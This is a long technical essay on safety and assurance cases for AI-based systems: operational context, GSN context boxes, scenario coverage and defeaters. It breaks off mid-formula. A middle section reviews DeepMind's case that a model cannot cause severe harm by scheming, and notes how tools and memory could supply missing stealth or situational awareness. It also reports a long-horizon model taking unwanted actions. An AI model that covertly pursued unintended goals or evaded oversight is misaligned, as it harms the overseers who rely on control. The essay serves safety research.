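The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument from the University of York is a template in Goal Structuring Notation with several layers. The top layer is an ethical argument that the benefits of the system, its remaining risks and its limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. The next layer has a safety argument for each system that uses AI, and the layer below has one for each AI model in the system. The argument for a general-purpose model can support the argument for a version adapted to one purpose.

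At Hospital A, the developer's argument about its language model would support the hospital's safety case for the triage assistant. That case would support an argument about whether the arrangement is fair to patients harmed by the assistant's mistakes.

An example from intensive care shows why Habli and colleagues include the social setting. The written procedure for intravenous drugs requires nurses to wait for a written prescription. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, a nurse may give the drug first and get the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. Testing the model or reading the hospital's rules would not reveal this problem.

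Habli and colleagues also find that claims about capability assume a context. They discuss a capability that Google DeepMind describes as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats. For harm to follow, a non-expert has to want to do it, have the materials, and have access to the model as a source of knowledge. The description therefore assumes a society with such people in it. This weakens the idea that developers can assess capability first and think about context later, because they have to imagine some user to design the test.

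Habli and colleagues accept capability tests. They want developers to show with high confidence that the model does not exhibit behaviour that would be alarming regardless of context, such as undermining human oversight. They would assess the safety risk as soon as the deployment context is settled.

Users of the template have to fill in its upper layers themselves, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies on real systems. A hospital knows what to write in those layers, but the developer of a public chat service has a harder job because the wider system consists of the service's servers, its filters and everyone who has an account.

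### Three harms as a test

The differences between the approaches are easier to see when an author applies all of them to the same harms:

| Harm | Khlaaf | Buhl and colleagues | Habli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger with a free account gets help making a pathogen | Covered only if someone assessing an application looks for it | Covered | Covered in the model's argument |
| The triage assistant gives an urgent patient a low category | Covered in the hospital's assessment | Not in their sketch, which deals with catastrophes | Covered in the hospital's system argument |
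| A user of a public chat service follows bad advice about a medicine | Covered only if the developer treats medical advice as an application | Not in their sketch | Covered only if someone writes a system argument for the chat service |

The approaches are compatible, and it seems best to use each for the harms it suits. A developer can follow Buhl and colleagues for catastrophes the model might help cause in any setting, while a company that builds a product on the model can follow Khlaaf for all harms that depend on how it is used. The BIG template shows how to connect the two assurance cases.

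The chat service is harder to handle because its developer is also its deployer, so the developer cannot leave the risk of bad medical advice for a customer to assess. The developer should therefore write a system case for the service that covers at least the common and risky uses. It can use its own records to identify the common ones.

### What frontier safety cases lack

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the safety cases proposed for frontier models with those in older industries. They list thirteen documents from developers, research groups and the UK AI Security Institute, and find that most of this work covers only whether a finished model is safe to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it did not crash in testing. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird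 hits an engine, for example, but as one of many steps.

One proposal is for a safety case to include evidence from the model's whole life. For example, a developer might remove material about dangerous weapons from the training data, add safeguards later and continue monitoring the model after release. The safety case would record all three decisions and the risk that remained after them.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize the lack of a systematic hazard and risk assessment, which in safety engineering begins by defining the system and its context. Much of the frontier work instead begins with a catastrophe and a dangerous capability, which can leave out smaller harms. They discuss goal misspecification, where training gives a model a different goal from the one its developers wanted, and ask whether it becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. A chatbot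 that tells distressed people whatever they want to hear could do psychological harm well below that threshold.

The criticism seems right about hazard assessment, but it does not independently support the BIG argument, because Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both papers. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that Buhl's group and others briefly discuss evidence from the whole life of a model. Their own example argument separates controls applied during development, at deployment and afterwards, but includes much less about who will use the model, or where.

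### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could do this only if it had both great skill at acting unnoticed and enough awareness of its own situation. It concluded from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

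In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this case from outside the company. Barrett and Bloomfield also worked on the RobotCorp example. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, and many of their objections concern context.

The top-level claim in DeepMind's diagram is about "AI model X in deployment Y". X and Y are placeholders, although the tests concern particular models. The text describes the deployment only as internal. The claim also covers every kind of severe harm, but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether the case was meant to include human misuse combined with scheming, or harm from ordinary mistakes.

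DeepMind's paper did not include a model of the system, meaning a description of its parts and how they interact, so a reader cannot tell whether the claim covers only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The reviewers wrote their own description with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and the people who approve the results. They say DeepMind tested only one of the eleven, the language model.

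The other components of an AI system can supply what the model lacks. A model that has little information about its situation during a test may get much more in deployment from its instructions, stored memory and the files it can open. It may also need little skill to act unnoticed if software links many harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence.

"Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers found no full account of which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would oversee them. The scope matters because a faulty change to Android or Chrome could reach billions of people, whereas one to a research script may just spoil an experiment. The reviewers cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one bad update to a security product crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The update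 went out through a trusted channel, so it did this damage without any stealth. Even if only DeepMind's staff use the model, a reviewer needs to know how well their systems are separated from the rest of Google's.

The case did not define severe harm either. In another paper, DeepMind described it as harm serious enough to significantly harm humanity and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they chose more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. That financial limit is a hundred times RobotCorp's. The conclusion that severe harm is unlikely could therefore mean very different things in two cases.

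DeepMind gave a rough period of validity, saying that the case should hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but it gave no measurable conditions under which the case would expire sooner. The reviewers think this is a serious gap because the case relies on the model being unable to plan, understand its situation or understand what other people think, and the developer is working to improve these abilities since they make a model more useful. The reviewers want DeepMind to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer holds.

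The reviewers call DeepMind's argument clear and its tests thoughtful, and they commend the decision to publish the tests as open source. They found the case unusually explicit for a public justification of deploying a frontier model, and DeepMind itself listed some of the objections to it. DeepMind also deserves credit for publishing its argument, because doing so gave outsiders far more to criticise.

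The document may also have been a research exercise. The model's public documentation cites it, which suggests a link to the release, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used the document to decide on deployment, and they judged it by the standard for one that supports such a decision. If DeepMind mainly wanted to try out a form of argument, it is normal for the document to contain placeholders.

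DeepMind may have a system model and a hazard analysis that it did not publish, so their absence from the paper does not prove that the work was not done. Contact between the reviewers and DeepMind was limited to some clarification of the top-level claim at the start and a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers attribute the shortcomings to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

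Many of the problems were apparent on a first reading. The reviewers say that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. A developer that wants a quick review could save everyone time by describing the context properly at the start.

### What a usable context statement contains

Such a description can be short. In the table's example, a fictional developer lets some of its staff use a new coding model before release. The middle column shows phrases that are too vague for a reviewer to know exactly what they mean.

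| Item | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Access | internal deployment | 400 named engineers in two teams, through the company's own interface; none of them can copy the weights |
| Tools and permissions | tool access | can read one code repository and run programs in an isolated environment without internet; cannot merge changes |
| Safeguards | guardrails | a named version of a filter checks each command; the system logs every action and keeps no memory between tasks |
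| Oversight | human in the loop | a second engineer reviews each change before merging it; a duty officer can stop every copy of the model |
| Number of users | limited use | at most 400 users and 2,000 copies of the model at once |
| Stage of release | pre-release | staff use until 31 May; public release needs a new review |

An engineer could check each entry in the last column against the company's records, and each entry affects the argument. If the model can merge its own changes, the second engineer no longer protects anything. If the number of copies rises from 2,000 to 200,000, the same number of reviewers will have far less time for each change.

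The oversight entry should distinguish between the person who gives the model its task, the person who reviews its output and the person who can stop it. If one engineer fills all three roles, the statement should make that clear.

For a public release, the developer would fill in the same rows differently. Access might be open to any adult with an account in certain countries, and no one but the user would see most of the answers. The developer should also list uses that the case does not support, such as controlling medical equipment. A hospital considering that use would then know that it had to start with its own assessment.

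### A new context at each stage

The stage of release should have its own row because it changes all the others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, staff use and public release. During research, OpenAI keeps its models in isolated environments. During staff use, it tests their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and monitors them closely. After release, it has to protect against misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale.

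A model can therefore pass through three contexts without any change to its weights. An assurance case for the research stage might depend on the model staying inside its isolated environment. That condition would make little sense for a released product that searches the web, so the developer needs a different argument.

The context can matter even before anyone uses the model for work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not claim to have reached that standard.

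Documents that apply to only some stages can mislead a reader who misses the limit. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with Californian and European law in mind. The framework covers released models, and it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A reader could easily take it for an account of how OpenAI handles every model it runs.

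Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal for a separate safety case for pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, if the team that approves staff use assumes that every user is a trained engineer, the team that approves public release has to know about that assumption to drop it. A single case with a dated context statement for each stage would make such assumptions easier to track than three unconnected documents would.

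Staff use can also reveal things that the developer did not think to write down. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported on limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. After seeing failures that its existing tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, built new tests, and added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish. The table has no row for how long a model may work on its own before a person reviews what it has done, so a developer of such a model should add one.

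## Setting the level of detail and testing for gaps

After identifying which conditions matter, an author has to decide how finely to describe them and then look for anything the description leaves out. These tasks are connected because a term that is too broad can cover a condition that nobody has examined.

### Too coarse or too fine

If a shuttle's developer lists only "people" in the operational context, that includes children, even if nobody has checked how the shuttle handles them. Similarly, if an office robot's developer lists only "doors", that includes glass doors. But Hawkins and colleagues also warn that too much detail produces more combinations of conditions than anyone can analyse.

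A broad category can also hide a high failure rate in a smaller group within it. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect one adult in 1,000 and one child in 50, and one pedestrian in 20 is a child. Tests on "people" would show about one miss in 500, a tenth of the rate for children.

Deciding when to stop dividing is harder. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining operating scenarios*, developers can rarely, if ever, define every scenario completely, so they should choose a level of detail that lets them understand the hazards sufficiently. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't define what counts as sufficient.

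*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a "uniformity hypothesis" as the criterion for when to stop adding detail. In software testing, this usually means assuming that a program treats every input in a category alike, so one input can represent the rest. A neural network makes occasional mistakes in any category, so a workable version would assume that its error rate is about the same throughout the category. The shuttle's developer could check this by splitting "people" into two age groups and comparing their error rates.

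For a safety case, the harm should be about the same too. Even if the shuttle detected children and adults equally well, the developer would still have a reason to separate them, because the same collision injures a child more severely.

### What pairwise tests cover

Ten attributes with four values each give 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about ten working years. Splitting every value in two would raise the total to more than a billion.

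Testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which means that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. Ten attributes with four values each have 720 such pairs of values, and a single test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed. The actual minimum is higher. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists the exact minimum as 19 tests for six attributes and 21 for seven, so ten attributes need at least 21. A known set of 26 tests covers fifteen such attributes, so 26 tests are enough for ten.

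| Coverage of ten four-valued attributes | Groups of values to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| every pair | 720 | 21 |
| every three | 7,680 | 64 |
| every four | 53,760 | 256 |
| every six | 860,160 | 4,096 |
| every combination | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

If all 26 tests pass, the developer knows that no pair of listed values is enough to make the system fail every time. A combination of three values may still do so, and 26 tests can include at most 41% of the possible three-value combinations. For example, the office robot might hit an obstacle if it is dark and one of its sensors has failed. A pairwise test set might include every pair of these conditions (an obstacle, darkness and a failed sensor) without including all three in the same test.

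Studies of software failures between 1999 and 2004 support testing small groups of values, according to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute. One or two parameters caused most of the failures, and nearly all involved no more than six. For example, pairwise tests could find a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. For very strong assurance, NIST recommends covering every combination of four to six parameters.

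Those studies predate modern machine learning. A conventional program usually gives the same result for the same kind of input, but a neural network may fail on one in ten images with a given pair of conditions, so a single test of that pair would have a 90% chance of passing. Wiesbrock also objects that combinatorial selection doesn't account for how often each condition occurs. None of the combinations tested will include a condition that is missing from the developer's list.

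### Dangerous scenarios that nobody has identified

Hawkins and colleagues use a diagram of overlapping regions to explain what may be missing. The largest region contains every scenario that could happen in the real world, and a smaller one inside it contains those that somebody knows about. The boundary of the operational domain model (ODM) crosses both regions. Inside that boundary, the scenarios the developers have identified are green, and those they have not identified are red.

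ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles without a fault, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can deal with known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its use. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and have to gather evidence that the risk from any they have not found is acceptably low.

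The two schemes fit together, as a few scenarios for the office robot show:

| Scenario | Known | Inside the ODM | Hazardous | What the developers can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot meets a person at a blind corner | yes | yes | yes | analyse it and add protection |
| The robot reaches a stairway | yes | no | yes | keep the robot away, and plan for a mistake |
| The robot steers around a new umbrella stand | no | yes | no | nothing |
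| A new mirror makes a corridor look longer to the LiDAR | no | yes | yes | search for such cases |

The mirror is a slightly unfair example, since it stops being unknown as soon as somebody writes it down.

Developers can reduce the number of unknown dangerous scenarios by identifying more scenarios or by narrowing the context. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy gives the example of a driverless car that may operate anywhere inside York's outer ring road. The developers could exclude some weather, some times of day, and pedestrianised streets, even at hours when vehicles are allowed to enter them. This would leave fewer unknown scenarios, provided that somebody keeps the car within those limits.

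More precise wording can have the same effect. Changing "doors" to "solid doors" takes glass doors out of the robot's context without any further analysis. The university would then have to keep the robot away from glass doors, but it would know about this restriction.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts can often give the range of a single condition, such as altitude. They find it much harder to describe how conditions depend on one another, for example how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, try to find the operational design domain (ODD) in records of past operation instead. They released the paper in January 2026 and have since revised it. The revised method works as follows:

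1. Turn each record into a point, with one coordinate for each condition, such as speed or altitude. Separate any records already known to lie outside the ODD.
2. Reserve some of the inside records for step 6 and merge near-duplicates among the rest. The remaining points are called anchors.
3. Give each anchor *i* an affinity function, α<sub>i</sub>(x), a bell curve that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Make the curve wider where anchors are close together, because an isolated record is more likely to be an outlier.
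4. Combine the curves into one score for any condition x: α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α<sub>i</sub>(x)). For example, two anchors that each contribute 0.5 give a score of 0.75.
5. Calculate the score at every record known to lie outside. If any score is too high, narrow the curve that contributes most to it, and repeat until all the scores are acceptable.
6. Use the reserved records to set a threshold, chosen so that no more than, say, 10% of new records from the same kind of operation would wrongly fall outside. A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches the threshold.

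The first tests used invented regions, so Christensen and colleagues could compare the results with the true boundaries. One region consisted of two separate discs. With 1,000 anchors, the derived region overlapped the true one by 86%, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, overlapped it by only 49% because it also included the empty space between the discs.

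A five-dimensional region was much harder. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the conditions that were outside the region. When the threshold was instead set from reserved records, the method rejected at least 93.6% of outside conditions in tests on three regions, including the five-dimensional one. A developer who picked a threshold because it looked plausible could therefore get a badly wrong ODD.

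Christensen and colleagues also tried the method on simplified versions of two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and another that advises them to turn.

| | Climb or descend | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of accepted conditions that were truly inside (precision) | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Share of inside conditions that the method accepted (recall) | 63.3% | 65.5% |
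| Share of all test conditions that were inside | 78.9% | 73.8% |

These figures are for the most lenient threshold tested. With a strict one, recall fell to 55.8% and 40.6%. The precision is high, but accepting every test condition would already have given a precision of 78.9% and 73.8%.

The aircraft tests also could not show whether the method can discover dependencies between conditions, which is what makes it attractive. Both known ODDs were plain sets of ranges, such as a relative altitude between −3,000 and 3,000 feet, with no such dependencies.

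In a separate test, Christensen and colleagues cut a hole in the climb-or-descend data by removing states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and eight seconds or less from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from the hole, and the method accepted 4.2%. When they also gave the method examples of excluded states, it accepted only 0.55%.

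### Frequent use and safe use

Such records show where people have used a system, but it may not be safe there. In the January version of their paper, Christensen and colleagues called the score a measure of closeness to "known safe conditions". In the revised version, they state that the score does not determine whether a condition is intrinsically unsafe.

Suppose a delivery fleet drives too fast through fog every winter morning and has so far avoided accidents only by luck. Because its records are close together, the method would place that speed in fog well inside the ODD and draw wider curves around those records. A quiet road that no van has used would fall outside the ODD, so the company would lose some deliveries. Including the fast driving in fog is a more serious error because it puts a false claim in the assurance case.

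Examples of excluded states help, as the aircraft test showed, but only if somebody already knows those states are dangerous. The records also have to include the right conditions. A robot's log without light readings cannot produce a limit on lighting. How developers encode a condition can also matter. In the turning system, headings of 179 and −179 degrees are two degrees apart, but the method treats them as far apart.

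The objection seems to rule out using the derived region as the safety limit, but the region is still useful for comparison with a description written by experts. Records outside the written limits mean that people have misused the system or that the experts forgot something. If there are no records inside the written limits, the case includes a claim about conditions in which nobody has operated the system. Christensen and colleagues similarly say that such comparisons can focus an expert review but not replace it.

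### How engineers in the car industry define context

The experts also have problems. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) spent about an hour interviewing each of 13 people who worked on automated driving. Seven worked for suppliers in Sweden and the United States, and four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan. The other two came from a Japanese research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. Four of them later formed a focus group that voted on the findings.

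All 13 interviewees accepted SAE International's definition of an ODD, but most thought it should also include the state of the vehicle's sensors and the behaviour of the driver, who might be distracted or drunk. They also worked in different orders. One started with the intended use, explored its context and derived the ODD from that. Another started with an ODD, derived uses from it and adjusted both until they matched.

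The focus group confirmed several problems:

- People used terms such as "good weather conditions" without agreeing on what they meant.
- Nobody had a standard way to argue that an ODD was complete.
- Teams made assumptions about the context without recording them as assumptions, so developers could not distinguish them from facts.
- The engineers who wrote the driving functions often had little part in defining the context, and misread it.
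- Teams that were unsure of the context chose a very narrow ODD and widened it slowly, which made development longer.

Unrecorded assumptions are probably the most serious of these for an assurance case. For instance, an engineer might assume that a measured quantity changes linearly. If the next team receives this assumption as a fact, nobody has a reason to test it.

The study had 13 interviewees, mostly from suppliers, so it cannot show how common these problems are. The focus group was also a weak check, because its members had helped produce the findings they voted on. But suppliers are well placed to see disagreement, since they have to work with several carmakers' definitions.

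Every interviewee complained about the lack of a standard, but this is now a smaller problem. In 2023 ISO published a list of driving conditions that lets an author replace "good weather" with a rainfall limit. In April 2025 the industry association ASAM published the first full version of OpenODD, which Christensen and colleagues describe as a structured data format for ODDs. A supplier and a carmaker can now exchange a description that software can read.

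Neither standard provides a way to determine whether the description is complete. Whether assumptions are recorded and developers are involved depends on how a company works, and finding out whether companies have improved would require another round of interviews.

### Review, simulation and field data

Hawkins and colleagues suggest three ways to check a set of scenarios, and each can miss different things.

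**Expert review** is the easiest method to start with. Hawkins and colleagues want reviewers with a range of experience, and a precise, consistent format to reduce ambiguity. Reviewers can notice that a list omits cleaners or fire drills, but people who start from the same document tend to overlook what it leaves out, as both groups did in the blood-thinner study by Potts and colleagues. Asking one reviewer to list scenarios before seeing the developers' version might help.

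**Simulation** can help reviewers picture a scenario correctly, as Hawkins and colleagues mention. A developer can also run thousands of variations and find, for example, that a harmless corner becomes dangerous when the robot carries a tall package. But a simulator contains only what people put into it. If all its doors are opaque, the simulated LiDAR will detect every one, and the developer won't discover that LiDAR can miss glass doors.

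**Field data** can reveal situations that nobody imagined. Developers compare what systems encountered in operation with the written scenarios and investigate whatever does not fit. However, the records often come from the system's own sensors. A robot that cannot detect a glass door will record an empty corridor, so the door may not show up in the data until the robot hits it. An independent camera or reports from staff would make the comparison much more useful.

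Testing can also miss rare scenarios. If a robot completes 1,000 trips and everything it meets fits a listed scenario, the true rate of unlisted scenarios could still be as high as about three in 1,000 trips, at 95% confidence. A fleet making 100 trips a day could therefore meet about two a week. This limit holds only if later trips resemble the recorded ones.

Developers can also use the same records to judge how complete the list of scenarios is, by noting when each new scenario first appeared. If a trial added twenty scenarios to the list in its first month and one in its sixth, the list is probably close to complete for that building and season. If it added another twenty in the sixth month, the developers should extend the trial or narrow the context before they rely on the list.

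## Writing the context into the argument

A description of the operational context has little effect on an assurance case until the author connects it to particular claims. Readers must be able to tell which conditions apply to each claim and whether anyone has shown that those conditions hold. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has three symbols for this. The latest version of the standard appears to be Version 3, from May 2021.

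### Context, assumption and justification

In a GSN diagram, solid-headed arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it. Hollow-headed arrows link a claim to its context, assumptions and justifications. An author can also link these to a strategy, a box that explains how a group of lower claims supports the one above. The examples in the table come from Hospital A, the invented hospital where a language model proposes triage categories.

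| Symbol | What it contains | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context (box with rounded ends) | a reference to a document, or a short explanatory statement | the claim or strategy, and everything that supports it | "Hospital A triage protocol, version 4" |
| Assumption (oval marked A) | a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | the same | "Ambulance crews report the patient's age correctly" |
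| Justification (oval marked J) | the reason for a claim, its wording or a strategy | only the claim or strategy it is linked to | "The argument treats each category separately because the harm differs" |

Context and assumptions apply to everything below them in the argument, so the author doesn't have to repeat them, but nothing there may contradict them. SCSC gives the example of an industrial press that is "acceptably safe to operate" within a named plant. Three context boxes refer to the press's design, its operation and the plant. If the owner moved the press to another plant, the third box would change, and someone would have to recheck every claim below it.

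A word can also change meaning between a claim and the claims that support it. SCSC warns that an author may support a claim about "software" with claims about application software only, forgetting the operating system. Hospital A would make the same mistake if its top claim covered all adults but a supporting claim used "patients" to mean only those who speak English. Both claims could be true, but the case would not support the top claim for adults who don't speak English.

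SCSC calls for a precise, checkable meaning for words such as "normal", "appropriate" and "timely", which are common in descriptions of operating conditions. A word such as "safe" doesn't need a definition, because the argument itself shows what the author means by it.

### Explaining a term or asserting a fact

"Triage nurses have three minutes per case" is a claim about the hospital, and an observer with a stopwatch could find it false. "Triage nurse: a registered nurse on duty at the triage desk" is a definition, which can be vague or unhelpful but can't be shown false by observation.

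In one of the standard's own examples, a claim mentions "the contractors", and a context box identifies the project's contractors as BTR Construction. This would be false if another firm had done some of the work, so it is a factual assertion, though it is easy to mistake for a definition.

*Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) describes how such a box can escape review. One reviewer checks the upper part of an argument and thinks that a box citing a hazard list only identifies a document, so there is nothing to check. Another checks the lower part, reads the same box as an assertion that the list is complete, and assumes that somebody has checked it. The system may then enter service with a serious hazard missing from the list.

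Graydon's remedy is to write every context box as a term followed by its meaning, and to judge the argument as if the meaning replaced the term. In the contractor example, the claim would become "BTR Construction carried out the work in line with the safety principles". Because the claim now names the firm, the argument needs evidence that BTR Construction did the work.

Graydon also reworks a published argument about an insulin pump. The original had a box for "details of diabetic patient types & usage environments", which left readers to decide what to do with those details. In the new version, "routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, to treat the conditions listed in the treatment guidelines. The completeness of the hazard log becomes a separate claim that needs support.

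The rule makes arguments wordier, as Graydon admits, but it seems worth the trouble for boxes that describe the operational context. Version 3 of GSN does not require it. Version 2.4 of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a format for exchanging assurance cases between software tools, adopts Graydon's definition in an informative chapter. But it also lets an author leave the meaning blank and refer to a document instead, which brings back much of the ambiguity.

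SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, a guide to converting GSN diagrams into the same format, treats explanatory context differently, turning the statement into a claim that readers accept without argument. Anyone converting a case automatically should therefore check the context boxes for factual statements first.

### Arguing that the context is right

If the description of an office robot's surroundings omits glass doors, nobody looks for hazards involving them. Every claim in the safety argument can then be true and well supported, and the robot may still hit a glass door. More tests based on the same description wouldn't reveal the problem, so the assurance case needs a separate argument that the description is right.

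Hawkins and colleagues provide a pattern for this argument in their SACE guidance. The main safety claim has a context box that refers to the operational domain model (ODM), the autonomous capabilities and the operating scenarios. A black square on the diagram, called an assurance claim point, shows that a separate argument gives reasons for confidence in that context. The separate argument has this structure:

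| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation | the claims about the ODM and the scenarios |
| **ODM:** it correctly defines the scope within which the system can safely use its autonomous capabilities | the claims about coverage and detail |
| **Coverage:** the ODM includes every element of the setting that may affect safety | the ODM validation report |
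| **Detail:** the ODM specifies each element in appropriate detail (one claim per element) | the ODM itself |
| **Scenarios:** the developers have completely and correctly identified the relevant operating scenarios | the scenario validation report |

For the shuttle bus, the coverage claim would require the ODM to include people, and the detail claim would require it to distinguish children from adults. The scenario claim would require the developers to have considered, for example, a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

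The evidence for the detail claim is weak, because the ODM can show that children are separated from adults but not whether that is enough detail. The validation report also covers the level of detail, so an author could cite it here, along with the hazard analysis that led to the distinction.

The pattern also has no claim that the description of the autonomous capabilities is correct, although that description is part of the operating context. If it wrongly stated that a person always loads the office robot's packages, the ODM and the scenarios could both look complete even though nobody had examined how the robot loads packages itself. An author should add this claim.

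"Completely" is a strong word for an open environment, where nobody can list every scenario. Elsewhere in the guidance, Hawkins and colleagues ask only for evidence that the scenarios are "sufficiently complete". The weaker wording is more accurate, provided the author explains what counts as sufficient. A separate branch of the safety argument covers operation outside the context.

### A faulty argument and its repair

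Suppose that Hospital A's first draft claims that the triage assistant is acceptably safe in its emergency department. The draft contains three common faults:

| First draft | Fault | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Context: "Staff are trained" | a claim hidden in a context box | Context: "Trained nurse: a nurse who has passed the hospital's course on the assistant." Claim: "Only trained nurses confirm proposals", supported by login records. Claim: "Trained nurses correct at least 90% of wrong proposals", supported by the results of an exercise |
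| Assumption: "Nurses have time to check proposals" | vague, and nobody owns it | Assumption: "Nurses have at least three minutes for every case." Owner: the lead nurse, who checks the record system's timestamps weekly and suspends the assistant if the time falls short |
| Supplier's module: "Notes include vital signs." Hospital's module: "The record system sends a note as soon as the nurse saves it" | conflicting contexts | The record system holds each note until it contains vital signs. Claim: "Every note sent to the assistant meets the supplier's condition", supported by tests of the record system |

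The 90% is invented, but some figure is necessary because attending a course doesn't show that a nurse can catch the model's mistakes. SCSC corrects a similar error in an argument about failure rates, where a fault tree appears in a context box although the tree is evidence for the claim. Relabelling "Staff are trained" as an assumption would make its lack of support obvious, but it would still be a poor choice because the hospital can easily find out who has passed the course.

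GSN requires an identifier and a statement for each assumption, but not an owner. The hospital could keep a register that lists, for each assumption, the person responsible, the date of the last check and what happens if the assumption fails. Once the lead nurse has a few months of timestamps, the hospital can replace the assumption about time with a claim and cite the timestamps as evidence.

The third fault arises between modules, which are separate parts of an argument, often written by different organisations. Each module in the table makes sense alone, but together they allow the assistant to read notes that lack vital signs, and the supplier has claimed nothing about such notes. In GSN, an author who supports a claim with one from another module also asserts that the two claims' contexts are consistent.

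To check this, the author has to see all the conditions on the borrowed claim, and some may be attached several levels higher in the supplier's module. SCSC therefore wants a module's interface, the list of elements it makes available to others, to include every context, assumption and justification that applies to each published claim, not only those directly beside it.

An author can argue that the contexts of different modules are consistent in a contract, which is a module that connects the others. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) includes an example in which modules B and C each support part of a claim in module A. The contract contains a claim that the contexts of B and C are consistent with A's context and assumptions, and a separate module contains the argument for that claim.

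That claim does not compare B with C. Suppose B holds only if nurses write notes at the bedside, and C only if they write them at the desk. If A doesn't mention where nurses write, both conditions are consistent with A, but they cannot both be true of the same note. The author should compare every pair of modules that support the same claim.

### Recording doubts

Version 3 also let reviewers draw challenges. A dashed arrow runs from a counter-claim or counter-evidence to the box or link in doubt, and a cross marks anything the challenge defeats. SCSC warns reviewers to choose the right target. Timestamps showing that nurses spend 40 seconds on each case would challenge the three-minute assumption. If the hospital has replaced its triage protocol, the old document may still accurately record the old rules, so the challenge belongs on the link between that document and the claim.

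An arrow in a diagram has little room for details. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a one-page form for each defeater, meaning anything that could weaken or invalidate a claim. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation, and arranged the form around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how.

The answer to "where" includes the affected component and the operational context in which the doubt applies. Without that limit, a reviewer can't test the doubt or tell whether it matters for a particular deployment. The form also has fields for the assumptions behind the doubt, the events that trigger it, and any monitoring.

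In one example, a drone flies beyond its pilot's sight and has to detect other aircraft. The claim is that it reliably identifies all nearby airborne hazards. The card limits the doubt to daytime flights in mixed visibility, such as low sun or partial cloud. In those conditions the sensors may disagree, and the drone can switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card gives a frequency of 15% in 100 test missions.

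The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but this is not available on every airframe and does nothing about cloud. The operator may therefore have to exclude some flights from the operational context, and Gohar and colleagues list limits on use among the possible responses. For the exclusion to work, the card should use the same terms as the context description. If the card has "mixed visibility" but the context description has a range in kilometres, a dispatcher can't tell which flights the doubt affects.

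The evidence for the cards is still limited. Gohar and colleagues demonstrate them on two systems and provide twelve more examples, but they have not yet run a study with users. They also warn that a team can fill in many cards about minor doubts and leave out the serious ones.

### Calculating confidence

Some researchers want to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion about a statement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three numbers add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, the usual formulas are:

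- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
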